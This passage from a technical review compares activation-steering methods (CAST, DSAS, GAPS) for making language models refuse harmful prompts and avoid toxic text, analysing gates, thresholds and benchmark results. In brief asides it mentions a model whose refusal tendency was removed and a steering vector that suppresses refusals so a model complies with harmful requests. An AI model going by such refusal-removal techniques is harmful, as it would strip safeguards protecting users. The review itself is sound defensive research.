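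The lost sign probably explains why harmful prompts sometimes score higher than harmless ones in CAST and sometimes lower. Lee and colleagues say only that different layers may represent a condition in different directions. But they extract c from centred states and then apply it to states that still contain the overall mean. Suppose all states have length 1, the overall mean has a component of 0.05 along c, and harmful prompts lie 0.02 above that and harmless ones 0.02 below. Harmful prompts then score 0.07 and harmless ones 0.03. If the mean's component at another layer is −0.05, harmful prompts are at −0.03 and harmless ones at −0.07, so without the signs they score 0.03 and 0.07. If the mean had no component along c, both groups would score 0.02 and the test could not tell them apart.

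The direction of the comparison can also differ between conditions at the same layer. At layer 7 of Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model based on Llama 3 8B, the gate for harmful prompts in general fires when the similarity score is below its threshold, while the gates for hate speech and sexual content fire when the score is above theirs.

### Choosing the layer, the threshold and the direction

Lee and colleagues choose these three settings with a grid search. They record every training prompt's score at each layer in the first half of the model, then try every combination of layer, threshold θ and direction of comparison. They keep the combination with the highest F1 score:

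F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts that trigger the gate, FP the number of harmless prompts that trigger it, and FN the number of harmful prompts that do not. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and the rule "act when the score is below 0.048". CAST applies the refusal vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24, so the check finishes before the intervention starts.

F1 counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a threshold that catches 80 harmful prompts with 2 false alarms has an F1 of 0.88, and one that catches 95 with 15 false alarms has an F1 of 0.90. The search would select the second threshold, even though many operators would prefer the first, especially where harmful prompts are rare. Moving θ by hand makes the gate stricter or looser, but Lee and colleagues did not explore this.

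Thresholds don't carry over from one model to another. Useful values for Hermes 2 Pro lay between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness gate for Zephyr, another chat model, needed a value between 0.4 and 0.6. By default, the *CAST* implementation in IBM's steering toolkit fires when the score is below 0.5. That default would probably make Hermes 2 Pro refuse nearly every prompt.

### Refusal rates with and without the condition

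The main experiment used 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Lee and colleagues compared each unaltered model with the same model under constant steering, which adds the refusal vector for every prompt, and under CAST. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

| Model | Harmful, unaltered | Harmful, constant steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unaltered | Harmless, constant steering | Harmless, CAST |
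|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

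Constant steering makes most of these models refuse nearly every prompt, including harmless ones. CAST keeps most of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts and adds few refusals of harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro, for example, refused 12 of the 500 harmless prompts under CAST, compared with 5 without steering. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought several weaker models close to that level without any training, including NeuralDaredevil, whose developer had removed its tendency to refuse.

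If we assume that Hermes 2 Pro refuses at its constant-steering rate when the gate fires and at its original rate otherwise, we can estimate from the figures that the gate fired on about 81% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones.

The results on harmful prompts call for caution for two reasons. First, the test prompts are probably the originals of the training prompts, which would make the test easier than one with unrelated requests. Lee and colleagues call the test prompts unseen, but the 4,050 training prompts are machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, and 4,050 is exactly nine times 450. Second, the method of counting refusals is crude. A reply counts as a refusal if a classifier labels it as one or if it contains any word from a list that includes "illegal", "violence" and "harm". A model that complied with a violent request could easily use one of those words.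 This problem affects the unaltered models too, so the improvement over them is more reliable than the absolute refusal rates.

### Combining conditions

An operator may want to block only certain kinds of content. Lee and colleagues built separate condition vectors for hate speech, sexual content, crime planning, legal opinions and health advice. They had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca prompts to fit each category while keeping a similar sentence structure. For example, a request for three adjectives that describe a day became a request for three derogatory terms for other people. They trained each vector by contrasting its category with the other four and the original prompts. The similar structure makes the vectors less likely to capture style instead of subject.

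CAST can combine conditions using ordinary logic. With the rule "if hate speech or sexual content, then refuse", it runs both tests, each with its own layer, threshold and direction, and adds the refusal vector if either is positive. If each test wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts, the combined rule wrongly flags between 2% and 4%, depending on how much the errors overlap. Other rules can subtract the refusal vector, so that the model answers questions it would normally refuse. When Lee and colleagues mixed both kinds of rule, the rules that add the vector generally became less effective at inducing refusals, because a prompt could trigger rules with opposite effects.

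Reversing a comparison makes a gate fire on exactly the prompts that did not trigger it before. This can restrict a model to one subject, for example by making it refuse every prompt that the health test does not match. Lee and colleagues found that such restrictions worked better for categories whose prompts were further in meaning from the others, as measured with vectors from a separate sentence model. Restricting a model to hate speech blocked other subjects more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions did. This is probably because prompts with similar meanings produce similar hidden states, so a threshold that captures one category also captures some prompts from similar categories.

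This is encouraging for toxicity detection, because a gate that is triggered by hate speech uses the same boundary. But GPT-4o had instructions to keep the other categories out of each prompt. Real requests, such as a question about the law on hate speech, can belong to two categories at once.

### Easy and difficult harmless prompts

The low false-alarm rate depends on which prompts count as harmless. One Alpaca prompt is a request for two countries that use the euro. A gate could distinguish such requests from those in Sorry-Bench by tone or format, without detecting harm.

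Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *AlphaSteer*, where they compared CAST with their own method. CAST reduced the accuracy of three chat models on two sets of mathematics questions to zero. Without CAST, Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of one set and 45% of the other correctly. In a plot of the scores for that model, most of the mathematics questions were on the harmful side of the threshold. Yet with CAST, the same model still answered 90.0% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, compared with 92.4% without it.

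This may be because the gate in this test fired on scores below its threshold, and the formula gives a low score to any state with little component along c. A prompt unlike those in either training set could easily produce such a state, so a gate that fires on low scores may tend to fire on unfamiliar input.

The failure on mathematics isn't inevitable, however. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, also ran CAST on Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.07 percentage points. But they found that CAST made models answer fewer harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. For each harmful prompt that had succeeded against a model, they generated ten harmless ones, five with the same structure and five with the same key words. The share that Llama answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8% under CAST. On Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 98.8% to 76.8%,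 while the MMLU score fell by about half a point. These losses occurred even though the team had chosen the threshold on validation data that included prompts of this kind. They are more relevant to toxicity than the Alpaca results, because much harmless text about abuse uses the same words as abusive text.

The gate also works better for some behaviours than for others. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that CAST's gate reduced the side effects of steering for refusal and hallucination, but that conditional steering underperformed on bias.

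### One check per reply

CAST checks only the prompt, which is its most serious limitation for toxic drift. According to the paper's appendix, the check runs only during the first pass through the model, which processes the prompt, although the main text suggests that generated text could also trigger the condition. IBM's code also runs the check only on the first pass, as does the version in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the original open-source framework.

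Mistral-7B continued the earlier prompt that ends "she's full" with a profanity. The prompt is harmless, so a well-calibrated gate would stay off, and CAST is no longer checking by the time the model produces the profanity. In a conversation, CAST would process the abusive reply as part of the next prompt and could react only then, after the user had read it.

The opposite problem arises when the gate fires, because CAST then adds the vector at every later step, even if the text has become harmless. This makes sense for a refusal, which should cover the whole reply. But if the vector steers towards non-toxic wording, a single false alarm affects every token that follows.

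Averaging over the prompt also dilutes brief abuse. In a 200-token prompt, a ten-token insult contributes only 5% of the average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may introduce a length-related bias and that the last token's state may be more informative for longer prompts. IBM's version offers the last token's state as an option.

Repeating the check at every token would take little compute. But the grid search sets θ for averages over whole prompts, and the states of single tokens vary more, so θ would need to be retuned. Lee and colleagues did not test per-token checks.

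They also did not measure the toxicity of the text that their models produced. Others have since done so, using CAST's gate to control steering away from toxicity. Fereidouni and colleagues found that CAST gave lower perplexity than constant steering at the same level of toxicity on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. They describe CAST as a token-level method, so their version may have repeated the check during generation. The benefit varies between models. In tests reported in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025), CAST cut toxicity from 25.5% to 11.5% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only from 18.5% to 14.1% on Gemma 2 2B.

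## DSAS: scaling the intervention token by token

CAST makes one yes-or-no decision per reply. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues developed at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, sets the intervention's strength separately for each token and each layer it steers. A probe estimates how toxic the current hidden state looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and DSAS applies that fraction of the full intervention.

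### Separating when to steer from how

DSAS has no steering method of its own. It takes any rule that turns a hidden state into a steered one and blends the two:

new state = (1 − g) · old state + g · steered state

Here g is the gate, the probe's estimate for this token at this layer. Suppose the old state is (1, 2) and the steering rule would turn it into (3, −2). With g = 0.05, the new state is (1.1, 1.8), close to the old one. With g = 0.9, it is (2.8, −1.6), most of the way to the steered state.

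If the rule adds a steering vector v with strength α, the blended state is the old state plus g·α·v. This lets an operator use a higher α than would otherwise be safe. At α = 2, a state with g = 0.05 moves by 0.1v and a state with g = 0.9 moves by 1.8v. Without a gate, α = 1 moves both by v.

A graded gate needs no threshold, but g never quite reaches zero, so harmless text always receives a little steering at every steered layer.

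*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) gives separate evidence that a gate can be added to an existing steering method. In its tests, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful answers with a fixed vector cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 48.7% to 15.8%. Adding a gate based on the nearest training examples restored the score to 48.9%, while the truthfulness score fell only from 61.0% to 58.6%. The gate and the task differ from those of DSAS, but both approaches use a gate to control a separate steering method.

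### The control set and the probe

DSAS needs three sets of example sentences. The toxic and non-toxic sets determine how to steer, as in other methods. The third is a control set of text that the intervention should not affect, and the gate is trained to distinguish toxic sentences from control sentences.

For toxicity, the control set is another sample of non-toxic sentences, so it adds little. It matters more when the desired behaviour is narrow. For example, if an operator wants the model to refuse, all the desired text consists of refusals. A gate trained on toxic sentences and refusals might learn to recognise refusals, and would then treat an ordinary story as toxic because it isn't a refusal. Training the gate on toxic and ordinary text avoids this.

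At each layer, training has three steps:

1. Run every toxic and control sentence through the unaltered model, and average the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence.
2. Find the first five principal components of these averages, and describe each average by its five coordinates.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a linear probe whose output is a probability, to separate the toxic averages from the control ones.

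The gate for a hidden state h is then

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·(h − μ) + b

μ is the mean of all the averages, and w and b come from the fit. A z of −2.9 gives g = 0.05, a z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 2.2 gives 0.9. The five components fold into w after training, so the gate costs one inner product per token and layer. With one text at a time on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, generation slowed from 26.9 tokens per second to 26.2 with steering alone and 24.9 with the gate as well.

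The probe uses the labels to decide how much weight to give each of the five components, so DSAS is less likely than CAST to follow an irrelevant difference such as prompt length. The team reduced the vectors to five components to prevent overfitting, since 64 examples are very few for vectors with more than a thousand entries. In cross-validation, however, probes trained on the full vectors did about as well. The clearest benefit of the reduction was that it made training 40 to 57 times faster.

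### Learning from sentences, acting on tokens

DSAS trains the probe on sentence averages because the labels apply to whole sentences. In a toxic sentence such as "you are a complete idiot", most of the words are harmless, and labelling every token as toxic would train the probe to treat "you" and "are" as signs of abuse. Averaging avoids these false labels, but DSAS then applies the probe to single tokens, even though it was trained only on averages.

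DSAS is likely to be overconfident, because single tokens vary more than sentence averages. Suppose that, along the probe's direction, the averages of toxic sentences centre on +1 and those of control sentences on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Logistic regression then learns z = 2x for an average at position x, so x = 1.5 gives z = 3 and g = 0.95. If single tokens have the same two centres but a standard deviation of 3, a token at 1.5 is only slightly more likely to come from a toxic sentence than from a control one, so the correct g would be 0.58, but DSAS would still use 0.95.

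Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested whether the gate is calibrated, for example, whether about 80% of the texts with g near 0.8 are toxic. On 600 labelled comments, half of them toxic, the average gap between g and the true share was small, between 0.025 and 0.049 for the three models. The gate's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.88. But this test also used averages, so it does not address the problem with single tokens. It pooled the predictions of all layers, which could hide opposite errors in different layers.

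The team argues that calibration is not essential because the gate only has to rank tokens correctly, while α sets the overall size of the push. This is only partly right, because the gate values also determine how hard each token is pushed relative to the others. Gates of 0.4 for a harmless token and 0.6 for a toxic one give the same ranking as gates of 0.05 and 0.9, but the first pair pushes the harmless token two-thirds as hard as the toxic one, and no choice of α can change that ratio.

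A more direct test used 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic posts, the gate's AUROC for telling marked tokens from unmarked ones was 0.70 for both Qwen models and 0.76 for Gemma 2 2B. This is better than chance but imprecise, since a marked token scored lower than an unmarked one in roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons. To prevent a toxic word, the gate must already be high one token earlier, when the model is choosing the word. The test did not measure this, because it read the gate at the toxic word itself.

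Using averages also affects the size of the push. A toxic sentence is mostly harmless words, so its average lies closer to non-toxic text than its worst tokens do. On Gemma 2 2B, the distance between tokens that the probe rated clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic was 2.84 times the distance between the averages of the toxic and non-toxic sets. The team thinks this is why DSAS works best with strengths above 1. The ratio is probably too high, though, because the probe selected the tokens. Picking the extremes of any spread-out set produces a large gap, even if the direction is unrelated to toxicity.

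### Three ways to steer

The experiments add the gate to three existing methods. One is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which adds the difference between two mean hidden states. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed this difference from pairs of multiple-choice answers that differed only in the answer letter, and added it at every token after the prompt. They found that large multipliers damaged the text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, information that a gate supplies.

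Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) began as a way to make models more truthful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on each attention head, picked the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' outputs by a fixed number of standard deviations at every step. In the DSAS experiments, ITI shifts the attention layer's output perpendicular to a probe's decision boundary.

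LinEAS, by some of the same Apple researchers, gives every entry of the hidden state its own multiplier and shift (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*). The researchers choose these so that the steered toxic examples have the same distribution of values as the non-toxic ones. To measure the mismatch for one entry, they sort both groups of values, pair them by rank and average the squared differences. If the toxic values are 1 and 3 and the non-toxic ones are 2 and 6, the mismatch is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Adding 2 to the toxic values, as a fixed vector would, reduces it to 1, but doubling them reduces it to 0. LinEAS fits all layers together, so each layer's correction accounts for the changes made in earlier layers.

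DSAS normally trains its gate separately from the steering rule. With LinEAS, it can also learn both at once by minimising

mismatch between steered toxic and non-toxic states + γ · change in control states

The second term is the squared distance that steering moves the average state of each control sentence. Without it, training does not push the gate down, and the gate settles near 1 for all text. The weight γ did not need careful tuning. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, toxicity stayed between 12.2% and 13.1% for γ from 0.02 to 5. At γ = 50, the penalty prevented nearly all steering, and toxicity was 23.1%, close to the unaltered model's 25.5%.

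### Bananas in place of abuse

To show the effect without printing offensive text, the paper treats bananas as the forbidden subject. The undesired set has 32 sentences about bananas, and the desired set has 32 refusals. The control set has sentences of similar form on other subjects, which makes it harder for the probe to rely on style. For example, a sentence about the scientific name of the banana plant becomes one about the scientific name of the domestic cat.

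The unaltered model continues "A monkey loves eating" with "bananas". CAA at strength 1 does the same, so the steering is too weak to remove the subject, but it still ruins a harmless text by continuing "Once upon a time" with a remark about creating an instance of a class in a computer program. With DSAS at strength 2, the monkey no longer eats bananas, and the fairy tale is again about an old man, now with many children.

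The gate protects harmless text, but where it opens, the quality of the output depends on the steering method. In the text about the monkey, LinEAS with DSAS gives a sensible sentence about apples, a pear and oranges, while CAA with DSAS produces text in which the monkey loves eating numbers and lives in a file. None of the examples is a refusal, although refusals were the target.

### Results at an equal cost

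For the toxicity experiments, the team trained on 32 sentences per set from RealToxicityPrompts and tested on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), 2,546 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, scored the output. The team also measured perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU.

Stronger steering nearly always lowers toxicity, so the table compares methods under the same limits on damage to the model. For each method, it gives the lowest toxicity at any tested strength that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, both relative to the unaltered model. MERA, another conditional method, moves a hidden state just far enough to bring a probe's toxicity estimate down to a set threshold.

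| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| MERA | 13.23 | 4.61 | 15.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.42 | 6.89 | 16.32 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
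| LinEAS and DSAS, trained together (ReLU) | 5.18 | 1.64 | 12.89 |
| LinEAS and DSAS, trained together (sigmoid) | 6.11 | 0.91 | 14.83 |

(All figures are toxicity in per cent. The sigmoid keeps g between 0 and 1, as in the formula above, while ReLU replaces negative values of z with zero and has no upper limit.)

The best evidence for DSAS comes from comparing each steering method with and without the gate, because nothing else changes. Adding the separately trained gate lowered toxicity in all nine cases, by 18% to 65%. Training the gate and the steering together gave the best result on Gemma but did worse than separate training on both Qwen models.

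DSAS does not consistently outperform existing conditional methods, although the paper says it does. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST's score of 11.13% beats every version of DSAS except CAA with DSAS. CAST also left MMLU accuracy at 74.3%, the same as the unaltered model's, while CAA with DSAS lowered it to 73.0%. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST and AlphaSteer are slightly ahead of ITI with DSAS. The choice of steering method matters about as much as the gate, since LinEAS without a gate beats CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer on the 1.5B model.

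Differences of about one percentage point mean little, because when Rodríguez and colleagues repeated their own TET tests with different random draws, the standard deviation was often around one point and sometimes more. Toxicity figures from different papers are also not comparable, even when the set-up looks identical. Rodríguez and colleagues measured 13.4% for the unaltered Gemma 2 2B, while the DSAS paper reported 18.5% with the same prompts and the same kind of classifier.

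### How fair the comparison was

CAST's gates were poor in these tests. Their F1 scores on the examples used to set them were between 70% and 73%, compared with 67% for a gate that fires on everything when toxic and non-toxic examples are equal in number. A better threshold may lie outside the range the team searched. They tried only values up to 0.05 and chose 0.049 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whereas Lee and colleagues had needed 0.4 to 0.6 for one model. On Gemma, CAST left perplexity and MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, so the limit on damage did not hold it back. According to the team, its gate stayed closed for most prompts, so stronger steering would not have affected them.

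Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer for a different task, making chat models refuse malicious prompts, especially jailbreaks, which are worded to get around safety training. It has no separate gate. A learned matrix Δ multiplies the hidden state h, and the model continues from h + αΔh. Δ acts only on the part of h that lies in directions where the states of harmless prompts have almost no component, known as their null space. Within that limit, a least-squares fit makes Δh as close as possible to a refusal vector when the prompt is malicious. For example, if harmless states all lie along the first axis, a matrix that uses only the second entry of h adds nothing to a harmless state such as (5, 0) but pushes a malicious state such as (4, 2) towards refusal.

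This protection requires many harmless examples. If the matrix only has to avoid 32 averages, it avoids at most 32 of more than a thousand directions, and other harmless text can easily have components in the rest. The DSAS paper attributes AlphaSteer's weaker results to overfitting on small sets. Its test shows that DSAS makes better use of a few dozen examples, but not that it would do better with thousands.

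Results on TET may also understate the benefit of a token-level gate. The TET prompts printed in the paper are open requests for offensive text, so a single check of the prompt, as in CAST, has a good chance of catching them. The paper does not separately test harmless prompts that lead to abusive text, where checking every token should help most.

An independent comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues found DSAS and CAST about even on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with nearly the same limits on damage. On Gemma-3 4B, toxicity fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS and 3.70% with CAST. On Qwen-3 1.7B, it fell from 6.42% to 4.06% with DSAS and 3.56% with CAST. If their version of CAST did check every token, the main remaining difference is that DSAS uses a graded gate and CAST an on/off one, and neither has a clear advantage.

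### When the probe is uninformative

DSAS assumes that a flat boundary separates toxic from control states. If toxic states lie at −2 and +2 along some direction and control states lie at 0, no single threshold separates them. With equal numbers in both sets, the best-fitting logistic regression outputs 0.5 everywhere, so DSAS steers all text at half strength.

Deliberately adding random noise to the hidden states used in training produced the same effect. As the noise grew, the trade-off between toxicity and damage for CAA with DSAS approached that of plain CAA, with about half the effective strength. Uniformly weaker steering gives no better trade-off than CAA alone, so the gain from DSAS must come from the differences in g between states. A stricter test would randomly reassign the same values of g among tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a randomly chosen share of tokens, and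 a similar baseline would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones.

The fallback, which Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe as safe, is no worse than the steering method without a gate, but it is worse than no steering for harmless text, which receives half of an intervention it doesn't need. An operator can switch off steering at layers where the probe's cross-validated accuracy A is too low, or multiply g by 2A − 1, which is 0 for a probe at chance and 0.5 for one with 75% accuracy. Neither step helps if the probe is accurate on its training examples but not on unfamiliar text, where g may be close to 1 even for harmless sentences.

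The DSAS gate also has no explicit memory. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) argue in *Right Token, Right Time* that a gate which reads only the current state cannot distinguish a brief lapse from a sustained drift. Their alternative keeps a running average of how far recent states have fallen short of a target, and uses both the current shortfall and the average to set the probability of steering the next state. If each new token has a weight of 0.2, one token with a shortfall of 1 raises the average from 0 to 0.2, and five in a row raise it to 0.67. In tests that included toxicity, this gate changed behaviour most when only a small share of tokens could be steered. DSAS does have some information about earlier tokens, because attention carries it into every hidden state. But its probe was trained on averages over whole sentences, and was not trained to distinguish a single swearword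 from the start of a tirade.

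## GAPS: asking of each neuron whether its value looks toxic

DSAS varies how hard it pushes from token to token, but every push moves all the entries of the hidden state. GAPS (Gated Activation steering via Posterior and Separability) also selects which entries to move. Fereidouni and colleagues give two reasons for leaving some entries, or neurons, unchanged. Many carry little information about toxicity, so moving them disturbs the model without making the text less toxic. Others do carry such information but already have values typical of non-toxic text, and pushing them further moves them away from the values the model normally works with.

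GAPS builds on CAST or DSAS. It keeps that method's decision about the token, g(h), and adds two masks, which have a 1 for each neuron to steer and a 0 for each neuron to leave alone:

h ← h + α · g(h) · (m_fixed ⊙ m_moving(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The fixed mask stays the same for all text, while GAPS recomputes the moving mask for every token. Suppose v is (−1, −0.2, 0.5), α is 2 and g is 0.9. Without masks, the push is (−1.8, −0.36, 0.9). Now suppose the fixed mask zeroes the second entry because that neuron carries no signal, and the moving mask zeroes the third because that neuron's value already looks non-toxic. The push becomes (−1.8, 0, 0).

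### Which neurons carry a signal

The fixed gate uses each neuron's AUROC, with the neuron's own value as the score. If a neuron's values are 3 and 5 on toxic texts and 1 and 4 on non-toxic texts, the toxic value is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.25 would be just as informative, because the neuron's value would usually be lower on toxic text. The gate therefore uses only the AUROC's distance from 0.5.

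Even a neuron unrelated to toxicity will rarely score exactly 0.5 on a finite sample. Its AUROC varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

σ0 = √((N1 + N2 + 1) / (12 · N1 · N2))

where N1 and N2 are the numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples. GAPS keeps a neuron only if its AUROC is more than 7σ0 from 0.5. With 700 examples per class, σ0 is 0.0154, so the AUROC must lie outside the range from about 0.39 to 0.61. The limit is strict because a model has thousands of neurons, and some will look informative by luck. For the 2,560 neurons of Gemma-3 4B, a limit of about 5.1σ0 would already keep the chance of admitting even one unrelated neuron below one in a thousand.

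The team used 700 examples per class to steer models away from concepts such as football. For toxicity it used 5,000, which lowers σ0 to 0.0058, so the gate admits any neuron with an AUROC below 0.46 or above 0.54. This requirement is weak because, if a neuron's values have the same spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.54 means the two averages are only 0.14 standard deviations apart. The gate tests only whether a signal is real, so it admits weaker signals as the number of examples grows.

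The 7σ0 threshold also rules out very small training sets. With 32 examples per class, the number Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used for DSAS, 7σ0 is 0.51. An AUROC can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5, so even a neuron that separated the two classes perfectly would fail.

Selecting neurons by AUROC is older than GAPS. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes AurA, which multiplies a neuron's output by 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) if the neuron's AUROC is above 0.5. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its output, regardless of the current text.

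Like a probe, AUROC can pick out neurons that predict toxicity without causing it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead selected a steering vector's entries by their estimated effect on the model's behaviour. On Llama 3.2 3B, keeping only 9 of the 3,072 entries in a vector that suppresses refusals reduced the rate at which it got the model to comply with harmful requests by only about 5%. This supports the idea that a few entries produce most of the effect, at least for refusal, but GAPS does not select neurons by their estimated effect.

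### Which neurons look toxic now

For the moving gate, GAPS fits two Gaussians to each neuron, one to its values on toxic examples and one to its values on non-toxic examples. During generation it compares the heights of the two curves at the neuron's current value x:

P(toxic | x) = f_toxic(x) / (f_toxic(x) + f_non-toxic(x))

GAPS steers the neuron only if this probability is above one half. The formula assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally likely beforehand, but an operator could change this assumption. Because each neuron needs only a few arithmetic operations, the gate takes about as much computation as adding the steering vector.

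Suppose a neuron's toxic values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and its non-toxic values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At x = 0.5, halfway between the means, the toxic curve has a height of 0.35 and the non-toxic curve has a height of 0.48. The toxic probability is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.48) = 0.42, so the gate leaves the neuron's value unchanged.

A simpler rule, the range test, would steer it. This test considers only the toxic curve and steers whenever the value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic mean, here from −1.5 to 3.5. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test to erase one topic at a time from a model's hidden states, setting a neuron to zero only when its value fell within the topic's range. On Llama 3.2 3B with news topics, this reduced accuracy on the erased topic by 93 percentage points, as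 much as setting the same neurons to zero at every value. It did less damage elsewhere. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points, compared with 66 when the neurons were always set to zero, and perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0, compared with 12.8.

The range test is better than no test, but it separates overlapping groups poorly. In the example, it would steer 98.8% of toxic values and 99.9% of non-toxic ones, because the narrow non-toxic curve lies almost entirely inside the toxic range. The moving gate would steer 66% of toxic values and 11% of non-toxic ones.

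### When the push leads away from both means

At x = −1.5, the same neuron's value is three non-toxic standard deviations from the non-toxic mean, on the side away from the toxic mean. The narrow non-toxic curve is almost zero there and the wider toxic curve is higher, so the toxic probability is 0.66 and the gate opens. Since v is −1 for this neuron, a push with α = 1 and g = 1 moves the value to −2.5, where the gate's formula gives a toxic probability of 0.997.

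Pushing the neuron further down makes little sense. If the Gaussians are right, the value is more typical of toxic text, but the remedy would be to move it up towards 0. The gate determines only whether to apply the push, and v always points from the toxic mean to the non-toxic one. In this neuron, the gate applies the push above 0.62, where it helps, but also below −1.29, where it does harm.

This matters more when more values fall in the harmful region. Here only 0.5% of non-toxic values and 1.1% of toxic ones do, but the share is larger in neurons that separate the classes weakly. For example, if toxic values have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1.2, and non-toxic values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the AUROC is 0.55, which is enough to pass the fixed gate with 5,000 examples. The intervention then pushes about 5% of non-toxic values away from both means.

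The Gaussian assumption also has the least support in the harmful region. Haider and colleagues counted a neuron as practically Gaussian if its cumulative distribution never differed from a Gaussian's by more than ten percentage points, and nearly all neurons passed. But in the example only 0.6% of toxic values and 0.1% of non-toxic ones lie below −1.5, so a neuron could have far more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts and still pass. On Llama 3.2 3B, average kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are, was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. These tests used news, encyclopaedia entries, film reviews and emotional messages, but no toxic text.

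*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, estimates both curves from histograms. Its gate does not steer any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the unwanted concept's mean, because estimates that far out are unreliable. GAPS replaced the histograms with Gaussians, which need fewer examples and less computation, and dropped the limit. Restoring the limit would protect values below −1.5 in the example, but not those between −1.5 and −1.29. Steering only when the value also lies on the toxic side of the non-toxic mean would fix the problem directly. Using one shared standard deviation for both curves would work too, since it leaves a single boundary midway between the means, as SASA's shared covariance does for whole states.

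Other methods adjust how far each value moves. Like LinEAS, *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) gives each neuron its own linear map, partly because the standard deviations differ between behaviours. If both distributions are Gaussian, a value that lies some number of toxic standard deviations from the toxic mean moves to the same number of non-toxic standard deviations from the non-toxic mean, on the same side. The value −1.5 is 2.5 standard deviations below the toxic mean, so it moves to 0 − 2.5 × 0.5 = −1.25, slightly closer to the non-toxic mean.

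A fixed push can also move a neuron's value too far when the value starts on the correct side. With α = 3 and g = 1, a value of 0.7 ends up at −2.3, more than four standard deviations below the non-toxic mean. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) limits this by choosing, for each token, the largest strength that keeps the steered state within the distribution of the desired examples, measured by Mahalanobis distance. GAPS uses the same α for all neurons and tokens and has no such limit.

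### Toxicity within a fixed budget

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 4B and on Qwen-3 1.7B, steering only at layer 15. They sampled ten continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and had a RoBERTa classifier label them. They report each method's lowest toxicity rate within the limits used in the DSAS tests, 5% for perplexity and 3% for MMLU. However, they measured MMLU by the average probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

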